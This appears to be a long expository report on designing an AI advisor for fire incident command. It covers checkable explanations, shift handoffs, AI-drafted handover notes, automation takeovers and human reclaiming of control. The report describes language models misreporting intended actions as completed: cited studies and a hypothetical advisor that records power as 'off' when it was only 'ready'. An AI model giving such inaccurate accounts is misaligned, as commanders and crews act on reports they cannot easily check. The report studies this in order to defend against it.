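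On the visual puzzles, explanations had no measurable benefit. In a separate study, 27 people first solved such puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer and finally an explanation. Their accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% and then to 48.8%, but their confidence rose only at the last step. Readers can check a verbal argument against the question line by line, but when they read a description of a visual pattern, they still have to work out the pattern themselves. This could explain the contrast with the verbal questions, but Cohen and colleagues did not vary how hard the explanations were to check, and only 20 people received each kind of help on the verbal questions. Explanations written by human experts also brought accuracy to only 55.5% on the same questions. Readers rated these explanations less clear, so they may have been harder to follow.

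The alarm experiments by Manzey and colleagues support the argument more directly, because participants checked nearly every alarm when checking was quick. But they stopped doing so when they had a third task, so a busy commander may skip even a quick check.

A recommendation can also be bad even when the reason given for it checks out. The reasons in the alien puzzles were easy to verify, yet overreliance reached 59% under time pressure. This may be partly because a second-best medicine also passed the check, since its intermediate symptom really did follow from the rules. Similarly, a commander who confirms that the wind has turned must still judge whether to withdraw the crew, which could be wrong if the crew is rescuing a trapped worker.

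### From online volunteers to fire commanders

Most of these experiments tested people recruited online, working on unfamiliar tasks in which a mistake cost them at most a small bonus. The alien puzzles put everything the volunteer needed on the screen. A commander knows things that no screen shows, such as which sensor failed last week, and that knowledge makes it possible to check a reason with little effort. Volunteers may therefore be worse than commanders at catching a bad reason. But they may also have had more attention to spare for it, because they had only one job and a commander always has several.

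Experience seems to reduce reliance on AI. Among the pathology staff, estimated reliance on the 0-to-1 scale was 0.18 lower for people with more than 15 years in the field than for those with less than five. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that AI helped novice reviewers most. A veteran commander may therefore be harder to mislead than an online volunteer, but also slower to accept a correct warning. Still, the veterans did rely on the AI to some extent, and the whole group relied on it more when the countdown ran.

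The countdown is a weak imitation of the time pressure at a fire. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists feel rushed because many cases are waiting, not because a timer runs out. Commanders feel both kinds of pressure, and they also have to keep listening for their crews. The experiments are a fair guide to what can go wrong, such as copying advice in haste or trusting a long text, but a poor guide to how often it will happen, so planners shouldn't apply the 59% or the 0.54 to a command post.

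### Fitting the explanation to the time left

Explanations seem to help mainly when people can check them, so the advisor should give a reason only if the commander has time to hear it and act on it. The time to spare runs from the message to the latest useful time. For the smoke, that was 10 minutes at 14:00 and 2 minutes at 14:08. The boundaries in this table are a design choice that planners should adjust after drills.

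| Time to spare | What the advisor adds | In the warehouse fire |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | A firefighter's motion sensor shows no movement |
| Up to about three minutes | A pointer to one checkable fact | "Upwind station turned at 14:07." |
| More than three minutes | A short reason | "The wind should turn at the upwind station by 14:07 and here by 14:25." |
| Any, if someone asks | Full reasoning | Wind readings, past forecasts and the evidence against the advice |

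The spoken pointer adds seven words to the 42 in the 14:08 warning, and the total of 49 just fits the 20-second limit. The map can show the station's reading beside a live picture from its camera, so the commander, or someone the commander asks, can see in a few seconds whether the wind there has turned.

Planners need to choose facts that would probably be different if the advice were wrong. "Solvents make the smoke toxic" would be true even if the forecast were wrong, so the commander can't use it to check the forecast. Ordinary software should copy each fact and its time straight from the sensor log into the message, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any conclusion, as ChatGPT did for the hotel reviews.

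The short reason at 14:00 takes about seven seconds to say and gives the commander a way to test the forecast. If the upwind station still shows the old wind at 14:07, the commander can tell that the warning has weakened without waiting for the advisor to say so. Somebody at the fire could notice that this reason was wrong, but would not notice an error in a paragraph about pressure systems.

The full reasoning belongs on a screen, where the deputy or planning chief can read it while the commander works. It should include the best evidence against the advice, because a one-sided case is most likely to persuade without informing. Nobody seems to have tested this layered arrangement on incident commanders. Swaroop and colleagues leave open how people under time pressure would use advice they must click to see, and the same question applies to explanations.

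If the advisor gives its reasoning only on request, people will probably ask for it when they disagree with the advisor, since that is when Spillner and colleagues' participants spent longest on it. A commander who has made the same mistake as the advisor will see no reason to ask. For an irreversible action such as opening the outfall, the plan should require the planning chief to read the full reasoning even when the commander and the advisor agree.

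## Briefing the person who takes over

By 14:40 the commander has been at the warehouse for an hour and knows things that aren't on any form, such as why the river outfall is still shut and how little the water has helped the eastern wall. A more senior officer has just arrived to take over as incident commander. In this transfer of command, the officer has only a few minutes to learn much of what the current commander knows. The advisor has recorded the incident from the start, so it can do most of the preparation for the briefing, but it can also include a false statement that the officer doesn't yet know enough to doubt.

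The arrival of a more qualified officer doesn't itself change who is in command. According to FEMA's course lesson *Transfer of Command*, that officer may take over under the agency's rules, leave command where it is and monitor the response, or ask a higher-level agency for a more qualified commander. Command may also change because the law requires another agency to take it.

### The five steps

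A short guide with the same title, *Transfer of Command*, sets out five steps for taking over an incident in progress.

1. The incoming commander assesses the situation in person, together with the present commander if at all possible.
2. The present commander briefs the incoming one, preferably face to face.
3. The incoming commander chooses a suitable time for the transfer.
4. At that time, someone notifies agency headquarters, the senior staff and everybody working at the incident.
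5. The incoming commander may give the previous one another job there, which keeps first-hand knowledge at the scene.

The briefing has to cover what has happened, the priorities and objectives, the current plan, who is assigned to what, the organisation, resources ordered or still needed, facilities, communications, constraints, how the incident may develop, and delegated authority. Form ICS 201, designed for these briefings, has space for the objectives, a sketch map, current actions, the organisation and a summary of resources, and it serves as a written record of the incident at that moment. The guide mentions no space on the form for constraints, how the incident may develop or delegated authority, so the outgoing commander has to add them. A newcomer to the warehouse, for example, needs to know that software is running the pumps, and within what limits.

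Under Google's handoff rule, the outgoing commander says "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stays on the call until the other person firmly acknowledges it. Someone studying a map may say "okay" without listening, so a fire service could require the words "I have command" instead.

Confusion about who is responsible is a common problem in hospital handoffs too. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) analysed 74 safety reports from orthopaedic departments. Confusion about which clinician was responsible during a transition accounted for 22% of the reports, and inadequate handoff information for 17%.

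The advisor needs notice of the handover as much as the crews do. It should keep sending questions to the outgoing commander until the handover is acknowledged, then send the new commander any that are still unanswered. Otherwise a request to open the outfall could expire while waiting for someone who no longer has the authority to answer it.

### How control rooms change shifts

Mistakes at a handoff can be disastrous. Parke and Mishkin (2005), in *Best Practices in Shift Handover Communication*, list miscommunication during a shift handover among the causes of the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform explosion, in which 167 people died. They also cite a study in which a quarter of air traffic controllers' operational errors came in the first 15 minutes after a relief briefing. That figure is less striking if controllers change over every hour, because those 15 minutes would then be a quarter of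 their working time, but Parke and Mishkin cite similar findings from oil rigs and other industries.

In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) studied how people manage the risks of handoffs in four settings where mistakes can kill. They listed 21 strategies and searched earlier field notes for evidence of each.

| Setting | Typical length of handoff | Hours of observation |
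|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle mission control, Texas | 10 minutes | 67 |
| Two Canadian nuclear plants | 10–15 minutes | 177 |
| A US railroad dispatch centre | 5–10 minutes | 60 |
| Toronto's ambulance dispatch centre | 1–5 minutes | 118 |

In all four settings, people handed over face to face and the newcomer could ask questions. Before or during the conversation, the newcomer checked the current state of the system on control panels or wall displays. Both people put off other actions until the handover was finished, and they completed short tasks before transferring responsibility. The newcomer then took over the tools and papers, including handwritten notes. Everybody nearby could see who was responsible, often because the newcomer had taken the seat or plugged in the headset. One ambulance dispatcher said it was "almost insulting" to plug in before the other person had finished.

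Some useful habits were routine only in mission control. The outgoing controller wrote a one-paragraph summary of the shift and worked beside the incoming controller for an hour. The outgoing controller also explained the team's position on possible changes of plan. For example, one controller thought a power unit with a hydraulic leak should be off during the shuttle's return to Earth. The incoming controller could then defend that view if somebody reopened the question. Parke and Mishkin likewise recommend passing on problems, hypotheses and intentions instead of a list of events.

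The observers found no setting that used readback, in which the receiver repeats a message to show that they have understood it, or that gave the information in the same order every time. Safety experts often recommend both strategies. Their absence is only weak evidence against them, because the observers had taken their notes for other purposes and may have missed some examples. Patterson and colleagues also didn't test whether any of the 21 strategies worked. Readback and a fixed order can be combined with open conversation, with the written page keeping the fixed order while the talk follows the newcomer's questions.

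### Questions that catch errors

A readback catches a message that the receiver misheard, but not one that was wrong to begin with. A question such as "Do you know that for sure?" can expose that kind of mistake. NASA's mechanical systems staff asked 75 questions during 16 shift changes, and Patterson and colleagues report that eight of them, an average of one every two handoffs, were attempts to detect errors. The staff used the other 67 to ask for updates or details, open new topics or confirm understanding.

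These questions are uncommon but may be valuable. People who have worked on a problem for hours can fixate on their first explanation and explain away whatever doesn't fit. Patterson and colleagues cite research in which a person with a fresh view was more likely to detect this kind of error. The newcomer didn't help form the old explanation and isn't embarrassed to give it up. For example, a commander who has heard for an hour that a job is "nearly done" may start to think of it as done, but a newcomer still has to ask whether it is.

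If a written briefing looks finished, the incoming commander may not ask questions about it. The outgoing commander should therefore leave time for questions after the incoming commander has read it, and the briefing should show which statements someone has confirmed.

### Catching up on the way

Newcomers ask better questions if they already know something about the incident. Patterson and Woods (2001), in *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, studied this because control rooms wanted to run with fewer people and call in experts when trouble started. Those experts have to catch up while the situation is getting worse and the people who could explain it are busiest. Patterson and Woods observed 16 shift changes during one shuttle mission and found that updates relied heavily on what the newcomer already knew. Controllers who had missed earlier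 updates risked being unprepared.

Mission control dealt with this by giving its on-call staff a 15-minute update every day, even when nothing was wrong. A fire service can't do that for a fire that started an hour ago, but its advisor can begin the update while the relief officer is still in the car. At 14:30 it could read out a summary and answer questions without interrupting the commander. The officer would then arrive knowing about the trapped worker and the river, and could use the face-to-face briefing to discuss what has changed and what looks doubtful. The summary shouldn't replace the joint look at the fire, because the officer would then see the fire only through the advisor's account.

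### Better briefings, mixed results

Hospitals have the best evidence on whether a standard briefing prevents harm. I-PASS is a format for handing over patients that covers illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, situation awareness with plans for what might go wrong, and synthesis by the receiver, who restates the main points. Starmer, Landrigan and colleagues introduced it at nine children's hospitals, and medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30% (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014).

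The rate of unpreventable adverse events changed little, from 3.0 to 2.8 per 100 admissions, which makes it less likely that the hospitals had simply begun to admit healthier children. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4. But Starmer and colleagues compared the same hospitals before and after the change, and other things may have changed as well. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The hospitals also trained their staff, observed handoffs and ran a campaign to keep the programme going, so it is unclear how much the format contributed. A follow-up at 32 hospitals, including adult and community hospitals, also had positive results, according to Medical Xpress (2022).

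Stenquist and colleagues examined 705 written handoffs in orthopaedic surgery. Eighteen months after the I-PASS format was introduced, eight of nine elements appeared significantly more often, but rates of readmission, infection, blood clots and delirium didn't change significantly. The study compared outcomes for 1,984 patients, while the first I-PASS study had more than 10,000. The format was also introduced mainly by email, and readmissions depend on much besides handoffs. The researchers checked whether each element was present but not whether it was correct, a limitation that matters even more when software fills in the form.

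A handoff format also has to be practical on a busy shift. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) reports that 79% of surveyed staff said they were satisfied with handoffs during the trial, yet staff used the written tool only 45% of the time and stopped when the trial ended. Interviews suggested this was because the tool required an entry for every patient, while staff wanted short notes about the patients who worried them and a message that the next person could answer. A commander will probably treat a long form the same way, which is a good reason to let the advisor fill it in.

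### What the advisor can prepare

Google calls keeping a live record of the incident the commander's most important responsibility. At a fire, the commander seldom has a hand free to write, but the advisor can maintain the record from radio traffic, sensors and its own actions. It can then use the record to draft a briefing that lists actions in progress, failed attempts and open questions. Failed attempts are easy to forget. In the well-run version of Google's fictional outage, an engineer finds that restoring the old software doesn't help, and the commander copies this into the record. Without that entry, the next shift might spend half an hour trying the same fix.

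Hospitals already use AI to draft similar handovers. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at three hospitals in Taiwan that retrieves each patient's records, drafts the handover one section at a time and requires a nurse to review and confirm the result. The average time per patient fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes to 1.2–2.5 minutes, depending on the hospital and shift. The comparison did not measure accuracy, and nurses would also have finished sooner if they trusted the drafts too much.

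Two other studies suggest that AI notes work better as drafts for a person to edit than as finished notes. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, physicians who started from an AI draft needed 43% of the usual writing time, and their notes were modestly better than those they wrote unaided. The model was small enough to run on the hospital's own computers, which would help at a fire where the network may fail. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that unedited AI notes had a 9.6% rate of incorrectness, against 2.0% for physicians' notes, and reviewers rated the AI notes less useful and less safe. Human editing may explain only part of the contrast, because the two studies used different models and Hartman and colleagues' model, based on Llama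 2, is now very old.

### What AI-written notes leave out and add

Patterson and colleagues wrote in 2004 that automatic logs could record changes in sensor readings but couldn't highlight the significant ones, the unexpected events or the urgent priorities. Language models can now attempt that selection, but they often fail at it. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected physicians' comments on 147 AI summaries. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and inventions or errors five times. In the one serious case among those five, the summary called a heart-valve disease moderate when a specialist had recorded it as severe.

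The gap between omissions and inventions was much smaller when reviewers compared every summary with its source. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) found omissions in 47% of 100 summaries and inventions in 42%. However, 15 of the 48 inventions it lists filled in words that had been blacked out to protect patients, which wouldn't happen in ordinary use. Most errors had little potential for harm.

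Both studies used versions of GPT-4 from 2023, and one of the tools could read only a few notes at a time. Newer models still omit important facts. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays, then used software to look for important facts missing from the summaries. Two clinicians reviewed the ten strongest candidates for each summary, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary as meaningful omissions. The summaries may have omitted more, because the clinicians reviewed only the software's top candidates.

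Omissions are harder to catch than inventions. A reader can check a statement by looking for its source, but to find an omission, someone has to go through the whole record and decide what the summary should have included. Lin and colleagues trained software on 5,000 earlier stays to identify the kinds of sentences that clinicians had carried over from the records into their own summaries. For a new patient, the software ranks the sentences in the record and a language model checks whether the summary covers the top 100, all in under 20 seconds. A fire service has far fewer past briefings to learn from, and a system trained on them would also learn the commanders' habitual omissions. A simpler rule would catch many of the worst gaps by keeping every logged task, request or danger on the briefing until a person closes it.

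The most dangerous inventions in an AI's briefing present an intended action as a completed one. Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, tested GPT-4o on 31 calls about patients with suspected heart attacks. Physicians gave the summaries an average of 4.6 out of 5. Yet several times, when the caller had said that a drug was ready or under consideration, the summary recorded it as given. Two summaries put events in the wrong order, and seven contained times that nobody had mentioned. Williams and colleagues found the same kind of error. In their study, the AI recorded a painkiller as given when a doctor had ordered it but the patient never got it, and reported interim plans as final.

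Wrenn and colleagues explain that this is hard to notice because the next physician can judge a blood pressure reading in the summary for themselves, but can't tell from the page whether somebody gave a drug. They suggest adding quotations from the transcript. At a fire, the log could also mark every action as suggested, ordered, done or confirmed. Ordinary software should copy these labels from the log, as it should the facts in a spoken warning, and the language model should write only the connecting prose. Hartman and colleagues' system already worked partly in this way, using fixed rules to take test results and medicines from the records.

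The advisor could also listen to the spoken briefing and point out what the two commanders haven't covered. Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*, tested models on 203 invented nursing handovers. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity in a number from 0 to 1. GPT-5.2 scored 0.85 at recognising which checklist items the nurses had mentioned and 0.84 at finding facts that a speaker admitted not knowing, though the second figure is based on few examples. It scored only 0.41 on uncertain wording in general, such as "should be going soon". The two nurses who labelled the transcripts barely agreed on what counted as uncertain, so it was unclear what the models should have found. An advisor might therefore remind the commanders that nobody has mentioned the river, but they can't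 rely on it to notice that "the power should be off" is a guess.

### The briefing at 14:40

The advisor drafts this page for the relief commander.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Situation | Solvent fire in the warehouse. Toxic smoke over the eastern side since 14:27. |
| People | Eastern crew and rescued worker out at 14:22. All crews accounted for at 14:35. |
| Objectives | Keep people out of the smoke, stop the fire spreading east, keep contaminated water out of the river. |
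| Under way | Water flowing into the loading dock since 14:32. Dock full at about 14:52. Advisor running the pumps, at 40–90% of maximum, until 17:40. |
| Completed | Dock checked and empty at 14:22. Power to the building off at 14:24. |
| Tried without success | Ten minutes of water did not cool the eastern wall. |
| On the way | Foam unit, due at 14:55. |
| Decision due | Whether to open the river outfall, by 14:55. Basin overflows at about 15:00. |
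| Commander's view | Open the outfall only if the dock fills. Use foam on the eastern wall. |
| Not known | Whether the fire door of the solvent store is shut. |

The two commanders look at the fire together, and the relief commander reads the page, which contains about 20 statements. If each had a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. Checking all 20 at 20 seconds each would take nearly seven minutes, so the relief commander should check the ones that the next orders depend on.

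The next order will send a crew with foam back to the eastern side. Foam is mostly water and conducts electricity, so the relief commander asks, "Who confirmed that the power is off?" The outgoing commander remembers the power company arriving but not who confirmed it. The advisor finds the radio message from 14:24: "Power company's on site, ready to cut the supply." Nobody had given the order to cut it. The advisor had changed "ready" to "off", much as GPT-4o did with the drugs, and a readback would have repeated the error.

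The outgoing commander orders the power cut, and the power company confirms it at 14:47. The advisor corrects the page but keeps the old entry in the log, because somebody may already have acted on it. The advisor should also send the correction to everyone who received the first version.

The relief commander still has to choose a time for the transfer. Because the overflow is due at 15:00, the question about the outfall must reach a commander by 14:52. A transfer at that moment would leave the decision to the person who knows least about it. Instead, the planning chief reads the advisor's full reasoning, and at 14:49 the outgoing commander approves opening the gate at 14:55 if the dock is full. The relief commander listens to this exchange and at 14:50 says "I have command". The dispatcher tells headquarters and the crews, the advisor starts addressing the new commander, and the previous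 one takes charge of the eastern side.

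## Moving control from the machine to a person

The relief commander took over from someone who had been making the decisions and could explain them. A pump operator who takes over from the advisor is in a worse position, because the advisor has chosen the pump speeds since the fire began and the operator has at best watched. This is a control transfer, in which a running task or machine passes from the advisor to a person, or back. It often comes at a bad moment, since it usually happens because of a problem the advisor can't handle.

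### Why watching is poor preparation

Engineers tend to automate what they can and leave the rest to a human operator. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained that operators of industrial plants therefore lose the routine work that kept them in practice but still have to handle emergencies, which need more skill than usual.

Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may overshoot too. At the pumps, such an operator might raise the speed too far, cut it too far, and then not know whether a pump is faulty or the last correction was wrong. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be there at night to keep the operators from switching the process to manual.

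People also need time to learn what a process is doing. Operators who run a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before they take over to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act at once has very little information to work with.

Having a person watch the machine doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them log the readings may not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

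A good automatic controller can hide a fault. If a pump is slowly clogging, the advisor raises the pump's speed to keep the basin steady, and the level looks normal until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual changes and to fail obviously. For example, the advisor could report that a pump now needs 85% of its maximum speed to move as much water as it did at 60% an hour ago.

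Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on other people's studies and experience in industry, and reports no experiment of its own. Several of these problems occurred together in a later accident.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet with two co-pilots at the controls. The captain had left the cockpit a few minutes earlier to rest. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and their readings diverged. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode with fewer protections against pilot error.

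The co-pilot on the right said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague said they had lost the speed readings, then read out fault messages in no clear order. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The recording ends 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection. All 228 people aboard died.

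AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) says French investigators blamed the accident on inconsistent airspeeds and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The aircraft would probably have flown on safely if the pilots had kept the nose and engine power roughly where they had been, but they had to work that out with no chance to prepare.

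Feedback then misled them, much as Bainbridge had warned. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds and stopped when the computers lost valid airspeed readings, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning came back, as if lowering the nose had made things worse.

Lack of training can't be the whole explanation, because both co-pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. One accident also can't show how much each cause contributed. Measuring that requires many takeovers under controlled conditions, which researchers have mostly studied in cars.

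### Hands return before understanding

Some cars drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, then signal the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of such takeovers, almost all in simulators. Average takeover times ranged from under one second to nearly 20. The slowest average came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown, so it partly reflects how long people choose to take when they aren't rushed.

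Drivers took longer to take control if they were holding a device, doing a visual task such as reading, or doing their first takeover of the experiment. They were also slower when the request was only visual or when there was none. Age had no consistent effect. An incident advisor should therefore request a takeover with a sound as well as on the screen, and allow for a slow response from an operator who is reading something else.

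Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, put the average across such studies at 2.72 seconds, but warn designers not to rely on averages, because a minority of drivers take far longer. Experiments often allow seven seconds, and Liang and colleagues cite evidence that many drivers still have a poor grasp of the situation by then. The studies they reviewed suggest between 5 and 15 seconds. Their own proposal is a budget for each takeover:

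time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

In the studies where both parts could be calculated, the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover 2.65, so more than two-thirds of the budget was spare time. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm, so a longer buffer isn't always better. Requests can also come far too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars requested a takeover only about half a second before leaving their lane.

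Takeover time usually ends with the driver's first deliberate action, which is weak evidence that the driver is ready. In the simulator experiment reported in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers pressed the takeover button after 3.12 seconds on average, and nobody took longer than 5.55. They needed another 3.89 seconds on average to bring the car under control, and the slowest needed 21.2.

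Understanding the situation can take even longer. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* cites an experiment in which people watched videos of traffic and tried to reproduce what they had seen. They needed 7 to 20 seconds to place the cars correctly, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast the cars were moving relative to their own. A driver can therefore be steering before knowing which lane is safe. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* mentions drivers who braked but could do nothing else to avoid a collision. It also cites researchers who recommend that in some situations the car should stop without asking the driver.

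The times don't apply to a fire, because most drivers drive often, whereas a pump operator may not have set these pumps by hand for months, and a basin fills in minutes rather than seconds. The order probably does apply, so a fire service that timed how fast its operators reached the control panel would learn little about how soon they could run the pumps.

### A fallback that doesn't need the person

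*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets rules for cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h. When such a system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It must make the demand more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which stops the car with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, but may start at once if the car or the system has a severe failure.

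For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. A car holding 130 km/h covers about 360 metres in the ten seconds before it brakes. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, normally the upper limit for this manoeuvre, takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. The demand must therefore come at least 19 seconds and about 520 metres before the event. For an unexpected event, such as missing lane markings, the system must issue the demand when it detects the event, so the driver has no guaranteed warning time under the regulation.

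In the video experiment, many people needed more than ten seconds to judge the speed of traffic. The ten-second rule is tolerable mainly because the car keeps driving during that time and can stop by itself afterwards.

These times are still current. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of amendments, shows four supplements up to 2025. They cover matters such as lane changes and electrical interference, and none concerns the timing of the demand. The UN adopted wider regulations for fully autonomous vehicles in June 2026, effective from January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Under a proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), Regulation 157 would not apply to a lane-keeping system already approved under the new rules.

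A stationary car is usually safe, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and stopping the warehouse pumps would flood the yard. Bainbridge's advice depends on how the process behaves. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can wait several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. If it fails within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. Engineers who can't provide one shouldn't build the process if its failure would be unacceptable.

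The pumps are in the middle group. Holding them at their present speed is safe only while the basin has room. Planners should therefore record each safe state and how long it lasts.

### Who has the controls

Late in the Air France flight, the pilots also lost track of who was flying. The co-pilot on the left said "controls to the left" and took over, but his colleague took control back almost immediately without announcing it. About two minutes later, both were moving their sidesticks at the same time.

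Pilots learn a three-part exchange to guard against both of them flying at once or neither flying. The pilot giving up control says "You have the flight controls", the other answers "I have the flight controls", and the first pilot repeats "You have the flight controls". The first pilot keeps flying until the other answers, and both look to confirm that control has changed hands.

The spoken exchange can't establish that the person who accepts control understands the situation. The co-pilot on the right said "I have the controls" as soon as the autopilot disconnected, and he was correct. A procedure for handing over control of the pumps needs both the exchange and some checks before it.

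1. The advisor warns the operator as early as it can, giving the reason and the time by which someone must take over.
2. It puts the pumps in a safe state, or holds them there, and states how long that state will last.
3. It lists what is running, at what setting, and any change that has not yet taken full effect.
4. It passes one function at a time, starting with the one that has the most room for error.
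5. The operator accepts each function aloud and shows that the control works.
6. The advisor confirms who now has control, and the panel shows the same name.
7. The advisor goes on monitoring for a set period without touching the controls.

If the advisor kept adjusting the pumps during the briefing, the operator would be learning speeds that had already changed. Holding the pumps steady gives the operator fixed speeds to check, but the basin may fill in the meantime. A sudden manoeuvre, such as diverting water, should finish before the transfer starts. Regulation 157 similarly lets a car delay giving up control until the danger of an imminent collision has passed.

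The regulation also lets the system give up control during a transition demand only if the driver is holding the wheel and either steers, brakes or accelerates, or is visibly attentive. At the pumps, the operator could similarly confirm control by reading the basin level from the gauge, changing one pump's speed by a few percent and watching the flow respond. That takes a little longer than saying "I have the pumps", but it can reveal a dead switch while the advisor is still able to help.

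Software can prevent one of the Air France mistakes by making the pumps accept commands from only one source at a time. If the advisor disagrees with the operator during the monitoring period, it should warn them, as it would warn a commander, but it must still not take back control. In cars, emergency braking stays on after the lane-keeping system switches off, but it acts only when a crash is imminent. Similarly, an automatic cut-off could stay on after the handoff and stop a pump only when it is about to run dry.

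### Twelve minutes in the basin

By 15:30, the outfall has lowered the water level in the basin and the commander has had the gate shut again. Heat then disables one of the two cables the advisor uses to control the pumps. The other still works, but it runs beside the same wall, so the advisor asks the pump operator, who is standing at the panel, to take over both pumps. The advisor holds the pumps at 70% of maximum.

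At that setting the basin fills by 10 cubic metres a minute, and it has room for another 120. That gives 12 minutes. The briefing and checks take 5 minutes and acceptance takes 1, so

12 − (5 + 1) = 6 minutes

remain when the operator has control.

| Time | Step | Time left before overflow |
|---|---|---|
| 15:30 | Advisor warns the operator and holds the pumps at 70% | 12 minutes |
| 15:35 | Operator has heard the briefing and checked the gauges | 7 minutes |
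| 15:36 | Operator has accepted one pump, then the other | 6 minutes |
| 15:46 | Advisor ends its ten minutes of monitoring | Depends on the operator's settings |

The operator can use the six minutes to correct a clumsy first adjustment. Opening the outfall takes five minutes, so there is also just enough time for that if the commander has approved it in advance.

If the basin had less than six minutes of room at the start, it would overflow before the operator had control. The advisor should postpone the transfer, or first drain the basin by running the pumps faster through the remaining cable. Suppose there is room for 40 cubic metres, and running the pumps at 90% speed lowers the volume by 10 cubic metres a minute. Eight minutes of draining would restore the full 12 minutes of room.

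Six minutes is a bare minimum. With seven or eight, the transfer can finish in time, but the outfall will open too late if the operator then can't control the pumps. Allowing for that failure takes 5 + 1 + 5 = 11 minutes, so 11 is a better threshold whenever the advisor has a choice. Planners should also base the briefing time on the slower drills, because an operator who needs nine minutes for the briefing and checks would have only two of the 11 left.

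The advisor can postpone the handoff only while it still has control. If the second cable fails with four minutes left, the pumps hold their last speed and there is no time for the full briefing. Bainbridge suggested that people can "buy time" in such cases with a response they have practised until it is automatic. The operator could set both pumps to 90%, watch the basin, and ask for the rest of the briefing once the level is falling.

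### When to switch, and when to switch back

A cut cable is a clear reason to hand control to a person. The decision is harder when the advisor still works but has begun to make mistakes. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model that choice in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* for AI agents working on long projects such as writing software. They assume that one error makes further errors more likely. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result makes its next diagnosis worse.

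Their model uses a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. In a simplified form of their simulation, the rate is

λ = μ + (1 − e) × H,

where μ is the ordinary rate, H is the extra risk from recent incidents, which fades with time, and e is the effort a human puts into checking, from 0 to 1. Suppose an advisor ordinarily makes one error an hour and two recent errors have added four more. At five an hour, the chance of another error in the next ten minutes is about 57%. If checking removes three-quarters of the extra risk, the rate falls to two an hour and the chance to 28%.

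The model has two modes, one directed by a human with AI help and one in which the AI works alone. A program sets how much to check and how urgently to switch modes, weighing progress on the project against running costs, instability and a penalty for each handoff. It controls the switching rate ν but not the exact moment of a switch, which happens within a time h with probability 1 − exp(−νh). If the average wait is two minutes, there is a 5% chance that nobody has taken over after six, which would be unacceptable at the basin. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which their model leaves out.

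They used real records only to test whether past incidents help predict later ones. One set covered 163 sessions of coding agents, and the researchers held back 78 of these, containing 52 incidents, for the test. The other had 950 task runs with 270 failures. In both, a model with a memory of earlier incidents predicted later ones better than a similar model without one. The researchers call the analysis exploratory because the labels were provisional and they had tried different versions of the model before the final test on the coding sessions. The records also do not show that a human taking over would have prevented any of the incidents or failures.

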